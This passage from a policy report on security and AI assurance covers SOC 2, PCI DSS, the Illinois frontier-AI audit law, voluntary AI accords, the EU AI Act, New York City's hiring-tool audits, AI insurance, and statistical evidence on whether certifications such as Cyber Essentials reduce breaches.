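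In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued SAS 70, a standard for reports on companies that process data for others. The reports were meant for the auditors of those companies' customers, and demand stayed modest until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. From late 2004, the Act required large listed American companies to report on their internal financial controls, including any at outside suppliers such as payroll processors, so they asked those suppliers for SAS 70 reports. Suppliers then showed the same reports to buyers who were worried about security, which SAS 70 was never meant to cover. The AICPA introduced SOC 2 in 2011 to cover it, and by the late 2010s buyers of cloud software routinely asked for SOC 2 reports, although no general law required them to.

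The card networks moved fastest. In December 2004 Visa, Mastercard and three others agreed on PCI DSS, a set of security rules for anyone who handles card payments. The largest merchants needed a yearly on-site assessment. The networks could fine a merchant's bank, which could pass on the fine or stop processing the merchant's payments. By the end of 2007, about three-quarters of the largest American merchants had shown that they complied, according to Visa.

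Other laws increased demand indirectly. California's breach-notification law took effect in July 2003 and required companies to tell people when somebody had stolen their data. Every other state followed, the last in 2018. These laws required no audit, but they made breaches public and expensive, so companies had a reason to check their suppliers. American banks developed a shared questionnaire for suppliers in the mid-2000s. In 2013, thieves got into the retailer Target's network with a refrigeration contractor's password, and many more companies began to worry about small suppliers.

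| Standard | First issued | Roughly routine by | Years | Main source of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | 1983 | 1992, for US government systems | 9 | Government purchasing |
| SAS 70 | 1992 | 2004, for suppliers that affect customers' accounts | 12 | A law on financial reporting |
| BS 7799 and ISO/IEC 27001 | 1995 | About 2015, for large international suppliers | 20 | Many separate customers |
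| PCI DSS | 2004 | 2007, for the largest US merchants | 3 | Contracts with card networks |
| SOC 2 | 2011 | About 2018, for cloud software in the US | 7 | Customers' purchasing departments |

The third column involves some judgement, because nobody records the year a practice becomes routine, but the differences are large enough to be informative. PCI DSS took three years because a handful of companies controlled the card networks that every merchant needed. ISO/IEC 27001 took about 20 because thousands of customers had to decide separately that they wanted it. SOC 2 took seven, but it had a head start because suppliers already had accountants and buyers were used to reading SAS 70 reports.

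ISO/IEC 42001 would already be routine if it had spread at the card networks' pace, but it is not. It would become routine around the end of 2030 at SOC 2's pace, or around 2043 at ISO/IEC 27001's pace. The combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering has a head start similar to SOC 2's because the accounting firms already have the clients.

### Why privacy certification grew more slowly

Privacy seals for websites date from 1997, only two years after BS 7799, but no buyer with comparable power made them a condition of doing business. The GDPR, which began to apply in May 2018, also left certification voluntary, and a certificate under it does not reduce a company's responsibility to comply. The EDPB did not approve the first European seal until October 2022.

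A company that pays for a GDPR certificate still has the same legal duties. A regulator may count the certificate in the company's favour when setting a fine, but that is a small benefit to a company that does not expect to be fined. Customers mostly protect themselves with a data-processing contract, which the law requires. Sarbanes-Oxley never mentioned SAS 70, but it created more demand for SAS 70 reports than the GDPR has for certificates, because listed companies had a duty they could not easily perform without such a report.

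### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the only American state that has enacted a law requiring audits of frontier AI developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first of the three to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

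The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected. The Act does not cover the payroll supplier, even if its agent behaves badly.

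The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures how much computing goes into building a model rather than what the model can do. A company that learned to build an equally capable model with fewer operations could keep that model outside the law's scope.

Each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to work on the company's premises.

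The auditor checks whether the developer complies with one section of the law, which requires it to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

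The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, but the company sets the thresholds itself. Suppose a company's framework says it will delay any model that gives substantial help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. The auditor can check that the company ran the promised tests and delayed the model if it crossed that threshold. The law does not require the auditor to repeat the tests or judge whether the threshold was right. The audit therefore mainly covers management and controls. The law addresses tests of the model's behaviour through the framework, which must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the company's own safeguards.

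The auditor's report must give the following:

- whether the company has substantially complied, with any material deviations and the reasons for them
- a detailed assessment of its internal controls
- the methods of the audit and the kinds of information reviewed
- the people who took part, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the lead auditor's signature.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the full report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and material that could threaten security or public safety, but must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The public will therefore see more than it normally sees of a SOC 2 report. State officials are also entitled to only a redacted copy, so they cannot easily check whether the redactions were justified.

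The law requires work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is no generally accepted standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer, so auditors will have to choose their own method. An accountant could use the general attestation standards, since the law and the company's framework together supply some criteria. An evaluation group such as METR would probably work differently. In the first year, reports on two developers could both satisfy the law but have little in common.

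Penalties are modest for companies of this size. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so the first fine could be less than the cost of such an audit. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, which gives injured people no new right to do so. Publicity may deter developers more than fines. From January 2027 they must file a yearly disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. When audits begin a year later, anyone can check that list against the reports on the companies' websites.

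### Virginia and the federal proposals

Virginia shows that a proposed mandate can shrink. The original bill, as described in VPAP's *HB797* (2026), would have let organisations apply to a state agency for a licence to verify AI systems. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, asked legislators to reject it, calling it a "broad, mandatory" regime without clear evidence that it would protect consumers or the public.

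Virginia's legislature kept only a study. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) gave a legislative commission until November 1, 2026 to report, including on what a framework for verification organisations would cost. If the commission favoured a framework, it also had to consider whether the state could license these organisations and which agency would do so. Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that legislators should be considering a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended. Even a licensing law would regulate the supply of auditors but might not require anyone to hire one.

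Congress could replace much of this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on audits by independent verification organisations. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, has "Independent Evaluation" in its full title. Illinois would let developers comply with its law by following a federal one, provided the federal audit and incident-reporting requirements were at least substantially equivalent to its own. Developers would then need one audit instead of several. But a federal law that overrode the states and required less would remove the only audit mandate of this kind.

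OpenAI has also proposed a federal framework, which would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. Khan (2026) argues in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the framework's outside audits and conditions for selling to the government depend on prerequisites that OpenAI doesn't state. Most of the American proposals share this weakness, because legislators can set a date for an audit much faster than anyone can write its criteria.

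### Voluntary pledges

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page text:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
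2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The arrangement is much like the way large companies organise financial control. It concerns controls more than behaviour, although one control is meant to stop models from getting into other people's systems. The participating companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually give auditors shared criteria.

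The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai similarly objects that the accord does not define a qualified or independent assessor.

Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could press the companies for their audit reports. But *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in August the administration had no plans to release its framework for vetting frontier models before launch. Only companies that might choose to take part would see the details.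 An auditor could not use that framework for an ordinary attestation, because the report's intended readers must have access to the criteria.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta signed the White House accord but not the Paris Call.

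Pledges like these may still create some demand. A company that has promised an outside audit will find it awkward to explain why it has none, and a customer can write the promise into a contract. But the pledges are weaker than the card networks' rules, which were also private, because a merchant that ignored those rules could lose the ability to take cards, while a developer that ignores either pledge faces no comparable penalty.

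### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has far wider reach than the Illinois law, but it creates less demand for outside auditors than its length suggests. It treats a system as high-risk if people use it for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring or marking exams, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The supplier of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it.

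For most of the sensitive purposes, the supplier carries out that assessment itself, and no outside auditor is required. For example, the supplier of a hiring tool checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the law, signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need assessment by an accredited outside body if the supplier has not fully applied harmonised standards. AI in a medical device or other regulated product follows that product's existing procedure, which often already involves an outside body.

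A market for attestations could still develop where the law allows self-assessment. An employer that buys a hiring tool has duties of its own and may not want to depend on the supplier's declaration. The Act also lets the Commission extend outside assessment to more of the sensitive uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough competent assessors. Checking this first is sensible, but it makes demand for assessors depend partly on their supply.

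The duties will also apply later than planned. They were due to start in August 2026 for the sensitive uses and August 2027 for regulated products, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. A supplier that had budgeted for an audit in 2026 can reasonably wait, especially while the harmonised standards are unfinished.

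### New York City's mandate for hiring tools

A law that requires audits can also fail to produce many of them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose candidates. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

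The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it requires an employer with a ratio of 0.6 to publish it but does not bar the employer from using the tool.

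For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues asked 155 students to look for the required documents as a job applicant might. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, fewer than one in twenty, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool, and others could decide that theirs did not count. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule a human decision. An employer whose recruiters consider a score alongside an interview can conclude that it needs no audit, and it does not have to explain why to anyone. The researchers called the result "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is obeying the law or ignoring it.

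The employer's incentives make this worse. An employer that commissions an audit and gets a poor ratio must publish evidence that a rejected candidate could use in a discrimination claim. If it instead decides that Local Law 144 does not apply, the worst likely outcome under that law is a small fine, starting at no more than $500 for a first violation.

The city did little to check employers' decisions. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Candidates rarely know that a tool has scored them, so few can complain. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about the law to the city's hotline, operators sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the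 Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Illinois avoids part of this problem. Few companies will qualify as large frontier developers, and they qualify based on computing and revenue, which are harder to dispute than how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. The fines are also much larger. But Illinois has the same gap in its criteria, because a developer can pass the audit with either a cautious framework or a lax one. Publication will help only if readers compare the frameworks as well as the auditors' conclusions.

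### What buyers ask for

Most companies that use AI will never train a frontier model or sell hiring software in New York, so demand for assurance reports on them will have to come mainly from customers. The early adopters of ISO/IEC 42001 were suppliers with large corporate customers. Amazon's cloud business announced an accredited certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025.

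ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have a long series of annual certificate counts to compare with those for ISO/IEC 27001, and comparing raw totals would be misleading anyway. ISO/IEC 27001 had 5,800 certificates in 2006, eight years after organisations could first get certified under its predecessor, BS 7799. To keep the same pace, ISO/IEC 42001 would need about that many by the end of 2031. Survey totals also depend on who responds. The ISO/IEC 27001 count fell by tens of thousands to about 48,700 in 2023, largely because data from China were missing.

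A single large customer can do more than a general trend to make a supplier get an audit. Suppose an audit of the payroll agent costs $60,000 a year, and a bank that pays the supplier $400,000 a year will not renew without one. The supplier buys the audit and shows the report to its other customers, some of whom start asking its rivals for one. SOC 2 spread roughly this way among cloud software companies, and the revised SOC 2 criteria could help AI assurance spread the same way.

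Governments are the largest customers, and they have used their buying power to require security checks from suppliers. Since 2014 the British government has required Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, for some contracts. American cloud suppliers need authorisation under a federal programme, FedRAMP, to sell many services to federal agencies, and this normally involves an outside assessment. In November 2025 the US defence department began to phase in its own cybersecurity certification for contractors, more than five years after publishing the first version.

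Public purchasers have been slower to ask for AI certificates. The White House's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI directs agencies to include terms on testing and monitoring in their contracts, but does not generally require an outside certificate. This is reasonable while certificates provide so little evidence of how AI systems behave. However, it means that each agency has to judge the tests itself and suppliers have no standard report to prepare. Requiring AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 in a few large government contracts would probably increase demand for certificates more than either of the voluntary pledges.

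### What insurers can and cannot do

Insurers could require an attestation before they sell cover, or charge less to suppliers that have one. Some have instead started by withdrawing cover. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI.

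Exclusions can indirectly create demand for attestations. If the payroll supplier's ordinary policy no longer covers its agent, a customer may insist on separate cover, and the new insurer will want to know how the agent behaves. AIUC sells certification and insurance together for this reason. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover from insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. That assessment becomes part of the contract because the insurer needs it to settle claims.

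The precedent of cyber insurance suggests that AI insurers may not ask for full audit reports. American insurers began to sell cyber cover in the late 1990s, mostly on the basis of questionnaires. Ransomware then caused heavy losses. According to the rating agency Fitch, claims on separate cyber policies in the United States rose from 47% of premiums in 2019 to 73% in 2020. Insurers responded by raising prices and demanding specific controls, above all multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at log-in. They could usually demand these controls without a SOC 2 report. An AI insurer might likewise require a person to approve every change of bank account, whether or not the supplier holds a certificate.

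To give a fair discount for a certificate, an insurer has to know how often insured agents cause losses and whether certified ones cause fewer. If claims are independent, an estimate based on n claims has a typical relative error of about 1/√n. For the estimate to fall within 5% of the true rate nine times in ten, the insurer needs:

n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

If one agent in 200 causes a claim each year, an insurer needs about 216,000 agent-years of experience to collect the roughly 1,080 claims required for a precise estimate of the claim rate. With 10,000 agents on its books, that would take almost 22 years, by which time no current model would be in use. An estimate accurate to within 20% needs only 68 claims, which would take about 16 months with the same number of agents. Insurers can therefore set approximate prices fairly soon, with a margin for error that customers will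 have to pay for.

The effect of a certificate is harder to establish. If certification reduced claims by a fifth, from 0.5% of agents a year to 0.4%, an insurer would need about 70,000 agent-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in an ordinary statistical test. If certification halved claims, it would need about 9,400 in each. Even with enough data, careful suppliers may be more likely to get certified, in which case the insurer would see fewer claims whether or not the audit had helped. The insurer could still offer a discount, because it only needs to know that certified suppliers are better risks, but the discount would not prove that certification had made anyone safer.

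These figures assume independent claims, which is often unrealistic for AI. Thousands of suppliers may build agents on the same model, so one new attack or faulty update could affect all of them in the same week. A fire insurer can spread its policies across many towns, but an AI insurer may struggle to find customers that don't share a model. It may therefore set low limits on cover, even for customers with good audit reports.

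Better public records would help insurers. Breach-notification laws gave cyber insurers some information about which companies had lost data and how many people were affected, though less about the cost. Illinois will require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, though the requirement is mostly limited to incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The reports will be exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the state will publish combined, anonymous figures once a year from January 2029. An insurer that wants to know how often an AI payroll agent sends wages to the wrong account will have to collect that information from its own customers.

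## Whether security and privacy certification has reduced harm

A government that requires security certificates needs stronger evidence than an insurer that offers a discount for them, because it wants certification itself to prevent harm. So does anyone who argues that AI should copy security assurance. Three questions are easy to confuse:

- Do the controls work?
- Does certification lead firms to adopt controls they would otherwise lack?
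- Do certified firms suffer less harm because they hold a certificate?

Even if the controls work well, certification may prevent very little, because the firms that apply for it may already have them.

### Why certified firms may look safer

Careful firms are more likely to seek certificates, and they would probably suffer fewer breaches without them. Researchers call this problem selection.

Suppose that careful firms have a 1% chance of a breach each year, careless firms have a 5% chance, and a certificate changes neither. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of the others are, the average rates are:

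Certified: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%

Uncertified: 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%

Certified firms would then suffer 63% fewer breaches, although certification had prevented none of them.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. Banks spend heavily on security and still suffer many attacks, because criminals want their money. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites a survey in which 50% of organisations with Cyber Essentials, a British security certificate, said that attackers had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never held it. Certified organisations were probably better at noticing attacks, or had sought the certificate because they were likely targets.

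Comparing firms of similar size in the same industry would remove some of this distortion. Choosing at random which firms get certified would remove nearly all of it. Researchers in India have run such an experiment on pollution audits, but studies of security certification have mostly had to rely on weaker evidence.

### What the Cyber Essentials controls can stop

The British government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks. It requires five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside assessor reviews its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent technical tests.

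The scheme's supporters often cite a government-funded assessment, *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), which found that the scheme's controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities studied. The researchers interviewed four small and medium-sized firms and modelled their networks on paper. They then took 200 vulnerabilities at random from public lists for 2013 and 2014 and judged, without attacking any real system, whether an attacker could use each one with and without the controls.

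About a third of the vulnerabilities in the 99% were only partly mitigated, mostly because a firm would stay exposed until the software's maker released a fix. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a later article by Such, Ciholas and colleagues on the same four firms, reports that of the 137 vulnerabilities that applied to at least one firm, the controls fully mitigated 95 (69%), partly mitigated 40 and did not mitigate two.

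The 2015 assessment also found that no vulnerability was mitigated without the controls. But a firm with no firewall, malware protection or updates is an unrealistic baseline, since most firms have some of these before they apply for a certificate.

Such and colleagues assumed that firms would apply the controls almost perfectly, and left out phishing, dishonest employees and attacks aimed at a particular organisation. They also chose vulnerabilities at random, which gave each one equal weight, whereas attackers concentrate on those worth their effort. Only about 5% of known vulnerabilities are ever used in real attacks. The 99% figure therefore shows that the controls address most technical weaknesses of a certain kind, but it doesn't estimate how many attacks they stop.

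Studying real breaches is a better approach. In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) used reports on 45 breaches from a company that manages security for others. They drew a diagram of each attack and marked where a control could have interrupted it. In one ransomware case, they judged that stricter configuration could have stopped the intruders from misusing ordinary Windows tools, and that a firewall could have blocked a later remote connection.

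Badva and colleagues concluded that the five controls could have stopped most of the attacks at an early stage. Once intruders were further inside, organisations often also needed other measures, such as back-ups and monitoring. Studying actual attacks is more realistic than using a random list of vulnerabilities, but once an attack is over, it is easier to see where a control would have helped. All 45 organisations had suffered a breach, so the study cannot show how often the same controls fail or succeed elsewhere.

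### Whether certification changes what firms do

The government's 2024 evaluation surveyed 606 organisations that held Cyber Essentials or had let it lapse, and 516 that had never held it. It asked the first group how far they would have adopted each control without certification, on a scale from 1 to 10. The averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2, so at face value certification had added very little.

DSIT warns that organisations may overestimate what they would have done without Cyber Essentials, and the follow-up interviews support this. Two firms already had most of the controls, but certification helped them find gaps. One, a large company, found that 500 to 600 of its machines were at the end of their supported life, and said that nobody would otherwise have been monitoring them. The other, the lighting manufacturer Marl International, already met about 90% of the requirements when it assessed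 itself. The outside assessment for Cyber Essentials Plus later revealed further faults that it could fix.

The most common main reason for getting certified, given by 35% of users, was that a government contract required it. Selection bias may be a smaller problem among these firms, because careless suppliers need the contract as much as careful ones do. Comparing suppliers before and after the requirement applied to them could have been informative, but the evaluation did not include this comparison.

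The evaluation did not measure successful attacks either. The evaluators thought attacks were too rare, and firms too reluctant to disclose them, for a survey to give reliable numbers. They relied instead on opinions. For example, 85% of users said the scheme had improved their understanding of security risks, but organisations that had never been certified reported similarly high understanding. The two groups were also hard to compare, because certification bodies passed the survey to their own clients, while the evaluators mostly telephoned the uncertified organisations and got a response rate of 6%.

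### Where the 92% figure comes from

In the October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the British cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said that the government could now prove that the scheme improves security. She cited insurance data showing that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, had published smaller figures in earlier years.

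| Year published | Difference in claims | What the published statements compare |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60% less likely | Certified small and medium-sized firms; comparison group not stated |
| 2023 | 80% fewer | Certified organisations and others with the same insurance policy but no certificate |
| 2024 | 92% less likely | Organisations with and without Cyber Essentials |

The 60% is from NCSC (2022), and DSIT quotes the 80% from the following year's review. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, published the 92% in September 2024 in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. NCSC (2024) attributed the figure to "research from insurers". In November, Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, wrote in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that the data came from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification.

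None of these statements gives the number of policies or claims behind the 92%, and a few claims could change the figure a great deal. For example, if certified firms would have made 25 claims at the uncertified rate but made only two, the reduction would be 92%. If they made five, it would be 80%.

The two groups probably also differ in how they got their insurance. Certified organisations receive the free cover, which pays up to £25,000, only if their turnover is below £20 million and they have certified the whole organisation. An uncertified organisation has to get cover some other way, and may buy it because it expects to need it. A certified firm may forget it has the free policy, or decide that a small loss is not worth a claim. According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, firms cannot claim on two policies and may opt out if they already have suitable cover. A firm with a larger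 policy would probably claim on that one, so the incident would not appear in the free policy's records.

Even if careful firms are more likely to get certified, that alone would not easily explain a difference as large as 92%. In the earlier example, if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, certified firms would suffer only 80% fewer breaches. For carefulness alone to produce a 92% difference, careful firms would have to make claims at no more than about a twelfth of the rate of careless ones. Certification may therefore have some effect, but differences in size, insurance cover and readiness to claim could also account for much of the gap. The rise from 60% to 92% in two years is another reason for caution, because Anne W says the basic set of controls has stayed the same since 2014.

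The government cannot check the 92% figure against its own records. In *Cybercrime*, an answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Narayan (2025) said that the government knew which organisations had certificates but held no data on whether they had reported an incident. He then cited the figure as grounds for confidence in the controls. An earlier answer on Parallel Parliament said that the government had no figures on payouts either, because the insurance was a commercial arrangement between IASME and certified organisations.

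National attack trends do not show whether certification reduces harm, because too few organisations take part. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that attacks in Britain were at record highs in 2024, but fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate that February. Breaches at certified organisations do not settle the question either. *Mind the security gap*, a University of Strathclyde dissertation, mentions well-known breaches at organisations that held Cyber Essentials at the time. These cases show that the certificate does not guarantee protection, but a scheme that prevented half of all breaches would still have many such failures.

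The wealth manager St James's Place required Cyber Essentials Plus throughout its network of partner firms and reported about 80% fewer security incidents, according to IASME. Because every partner had to join, the fall is less likely to reflect careful firms choosing certification. But the company does not appear to have compared its partners with similar firms outside the network, so other changes over the same period could explain some of the fall.

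The government could also have run a randomised trial when it paid for 311 small organisations to get Cyber Essentials Plus. It could have chosen them at random from a larger group of applicants, then compared breaches among those it funded and those it didn't. With about 300 organisations in each group, the trial would probably have detected a fall in the yearly breach rate from 5% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 2.5% would have required about 900 in each.

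### Having a control and running it well

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review in the Journal of Cyber Policy, examines security controls rather than certificates. It brings together 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from academia, that relate these controls to outcomes at real organisations. Two controls consistently performed best. The most effective was reducing the "attack surface", for example by closing unused connections to the internet, followed by installing security updates quickly. The review concludes that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one.

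A Microsoft study found that multi-factor authentication cut an individual account's risk of takeover by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared 11 controls across whole organisations, this one had the weakest association with fewer claims, possibly because firms introduce it unevenly. A company that protects 990 of its 1,000 accounts still leaves ten that an intruder could exploit, and an auditor who asked only whether the company used multi-factor authentication would miss them.

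Selection affects these studies as well. In one, 69% of ransomware victims that used multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not restore locked files, so the difference probably arose because firms that used it also had better security in general, including better recovery plans.

Size can distort comparisons even more. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Dozens of measures of security explained only another 3%. Another study found that revenue was the best predictor of whether a firm would make an insurance claim. A comparison of certified and uncertified firms that ignores size could therefore make firms look more secure just because they are smaller.

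The 92% reduction claimed for Cyber Essentials also looks high compared with these results. The strongest control in Marsh's study, hardening systems against attack, was associated with firms being 5.58 times less likely to make a claim, a reduction of about 82%. In an Israeli survey, firms with six easy controls were about half as likely to report an attack as those without them (42% compared with 80%). The studies measured different outcomes, but it would be odd if a basic certificate outperformed the controls it is meant to encourage.

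*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* also argues that laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because most of the studies found correlations and none tested such a law. Auditors can also check some aspects of how well a control works. Marsh found fewer claims among firms that fixed serious vulnerabilities within seven days, and an auditor can check whether a firm meets that deadline, much as they check whether it closes leavers' accounts on time. An auditor of an AI payroll agent could likewise check how quickly the supplier responds to a newly discovered attack, as well as whether a filter is in place.

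### ISO/IEC 27001

Researchers studying the effects of ISO/IEC 27001 certification have often looked at company finances. Deane and co-authors (2019), for example, studied share prices around the time companies announced certification and reported a positive reaction. A rise in share price suggests that investors expect the company to earn more, perhaps because it can now bid for contracts that require a certificate, but it does not show that the company will lose less data.

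A more direct claim for the standard is that no certified company suffered any of the largest breaches of 2014 and 2015. Even if true, this is very weak evidence that certification prevents breaches, because few companies held certificates. The table below uses hypothetical shares of certified companies to show what a list of the 20 largest breaches would look like if certification made no difference.

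| Companies with a certificate | Certified companies expected in the list | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 2% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 5% | 1 | 36% |
| 15% | 3 | 4% |

If 2% of companies had certificates, a list of 20 breaches would contain no certified company two times in three by chance alone. Even if certification doubled the risk of a large breach, the list would contain no certified company about 45% of the time. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only if the list had about 150 breaches and no certified victim. The real share of companies with certificates was probably low, since there were about 27,500 certificates worldwide and American companies, which suffered many of the best-known breaches, held relatively few of them.

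In December 2017 MarketWatch reported that a unit of the accounting firm EY had certified Equifax, the American credit agency, under ISO/IEC 27001 before the breach that exposed the data of about 147 million people. Neither this one case nor a short list of certified companies without breaches is a good guide to the average effect of certification.

DSIT's evaluators surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO/IEC 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but the result fits ISO/IEC 27001's focus on management, because an organisation can have a sound process for deciding which controls it needs and still lack some basic ones.

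### Card payments and health care

Far more breach investigations have covered PCI DSS, the card industry's security rules. Verizon, which both investigates breaches and assesses compliance, said in its 2015 report on PCI DSS that none of the breached companies it had investigated in ten years was fully compliant at the time of the breach. Unlike the ISO/IEC 27001 claim, this result is unlikely to be due to chance. Verizon also found that about one in five companies was fully compliant at an interim check. If compliant companies were as likely to be breached as others, the chance of finding none among 20 breached companies would be 0.8^20, or about 1%.

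But investigators look at a breached company with hindsight, and the breach is often evidence that the company broke a rule. If thieves installed malicious software, the company's protection against malware had probably failed. Investigators are therefore very unlikely to find a breached company compliant, however useful the rules are. Verizon did find that breached companies had done worse than its other clients on most of the standard's 12 main requirements. That is better evidence, though the investigators still knew which companies had suffered a breach.

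The chief executive of Target, an American retailer, said that assessors had certified the company as compliant in September 2013. Two months later, thieves began to steal the details of about 40 million payment cards. Staff of a US Senate committee later concluded that Target had apparently failed to respond to several automatic warnings from its security software. A bank that relied on the September certificate could not have known this, and a later finding of non-compliance would have come too late to help it.

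HITRUST, an American company whose security certificates are common in health care, publishes breach rates for its customers. According to its 2024 report, 0.64% of certified environments had reported a breach over the previous two years, and its 2025 report gave a rate of 0.59% for 2024. HITRUST cites these figures as evidence that more than 99% of certified environments stayed free of breaches.

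The rates are low, but HITRUST does not compare them with the rates for similar organisations without its certificate. American health care organisations reported more than 700 large breaches to the government in 2023. The reporting rules cover roughly 700,000 providers and insurers, so about one in 1,000 had such a breach, a lower rate than HITRUST's. This rough comparison is not evidence that HITRUST certification is harmful, because most of those organisations are small practices and the two sources count breaches differently. Without a suitable comparison group, the 99.4% figure does not show that certification works either. HITRUST could produce a much better estimate by comparing its customers with uncertified organisations of the same size and type, using breach reports that both groups must file.

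### Privacy seals that attracted worse websites

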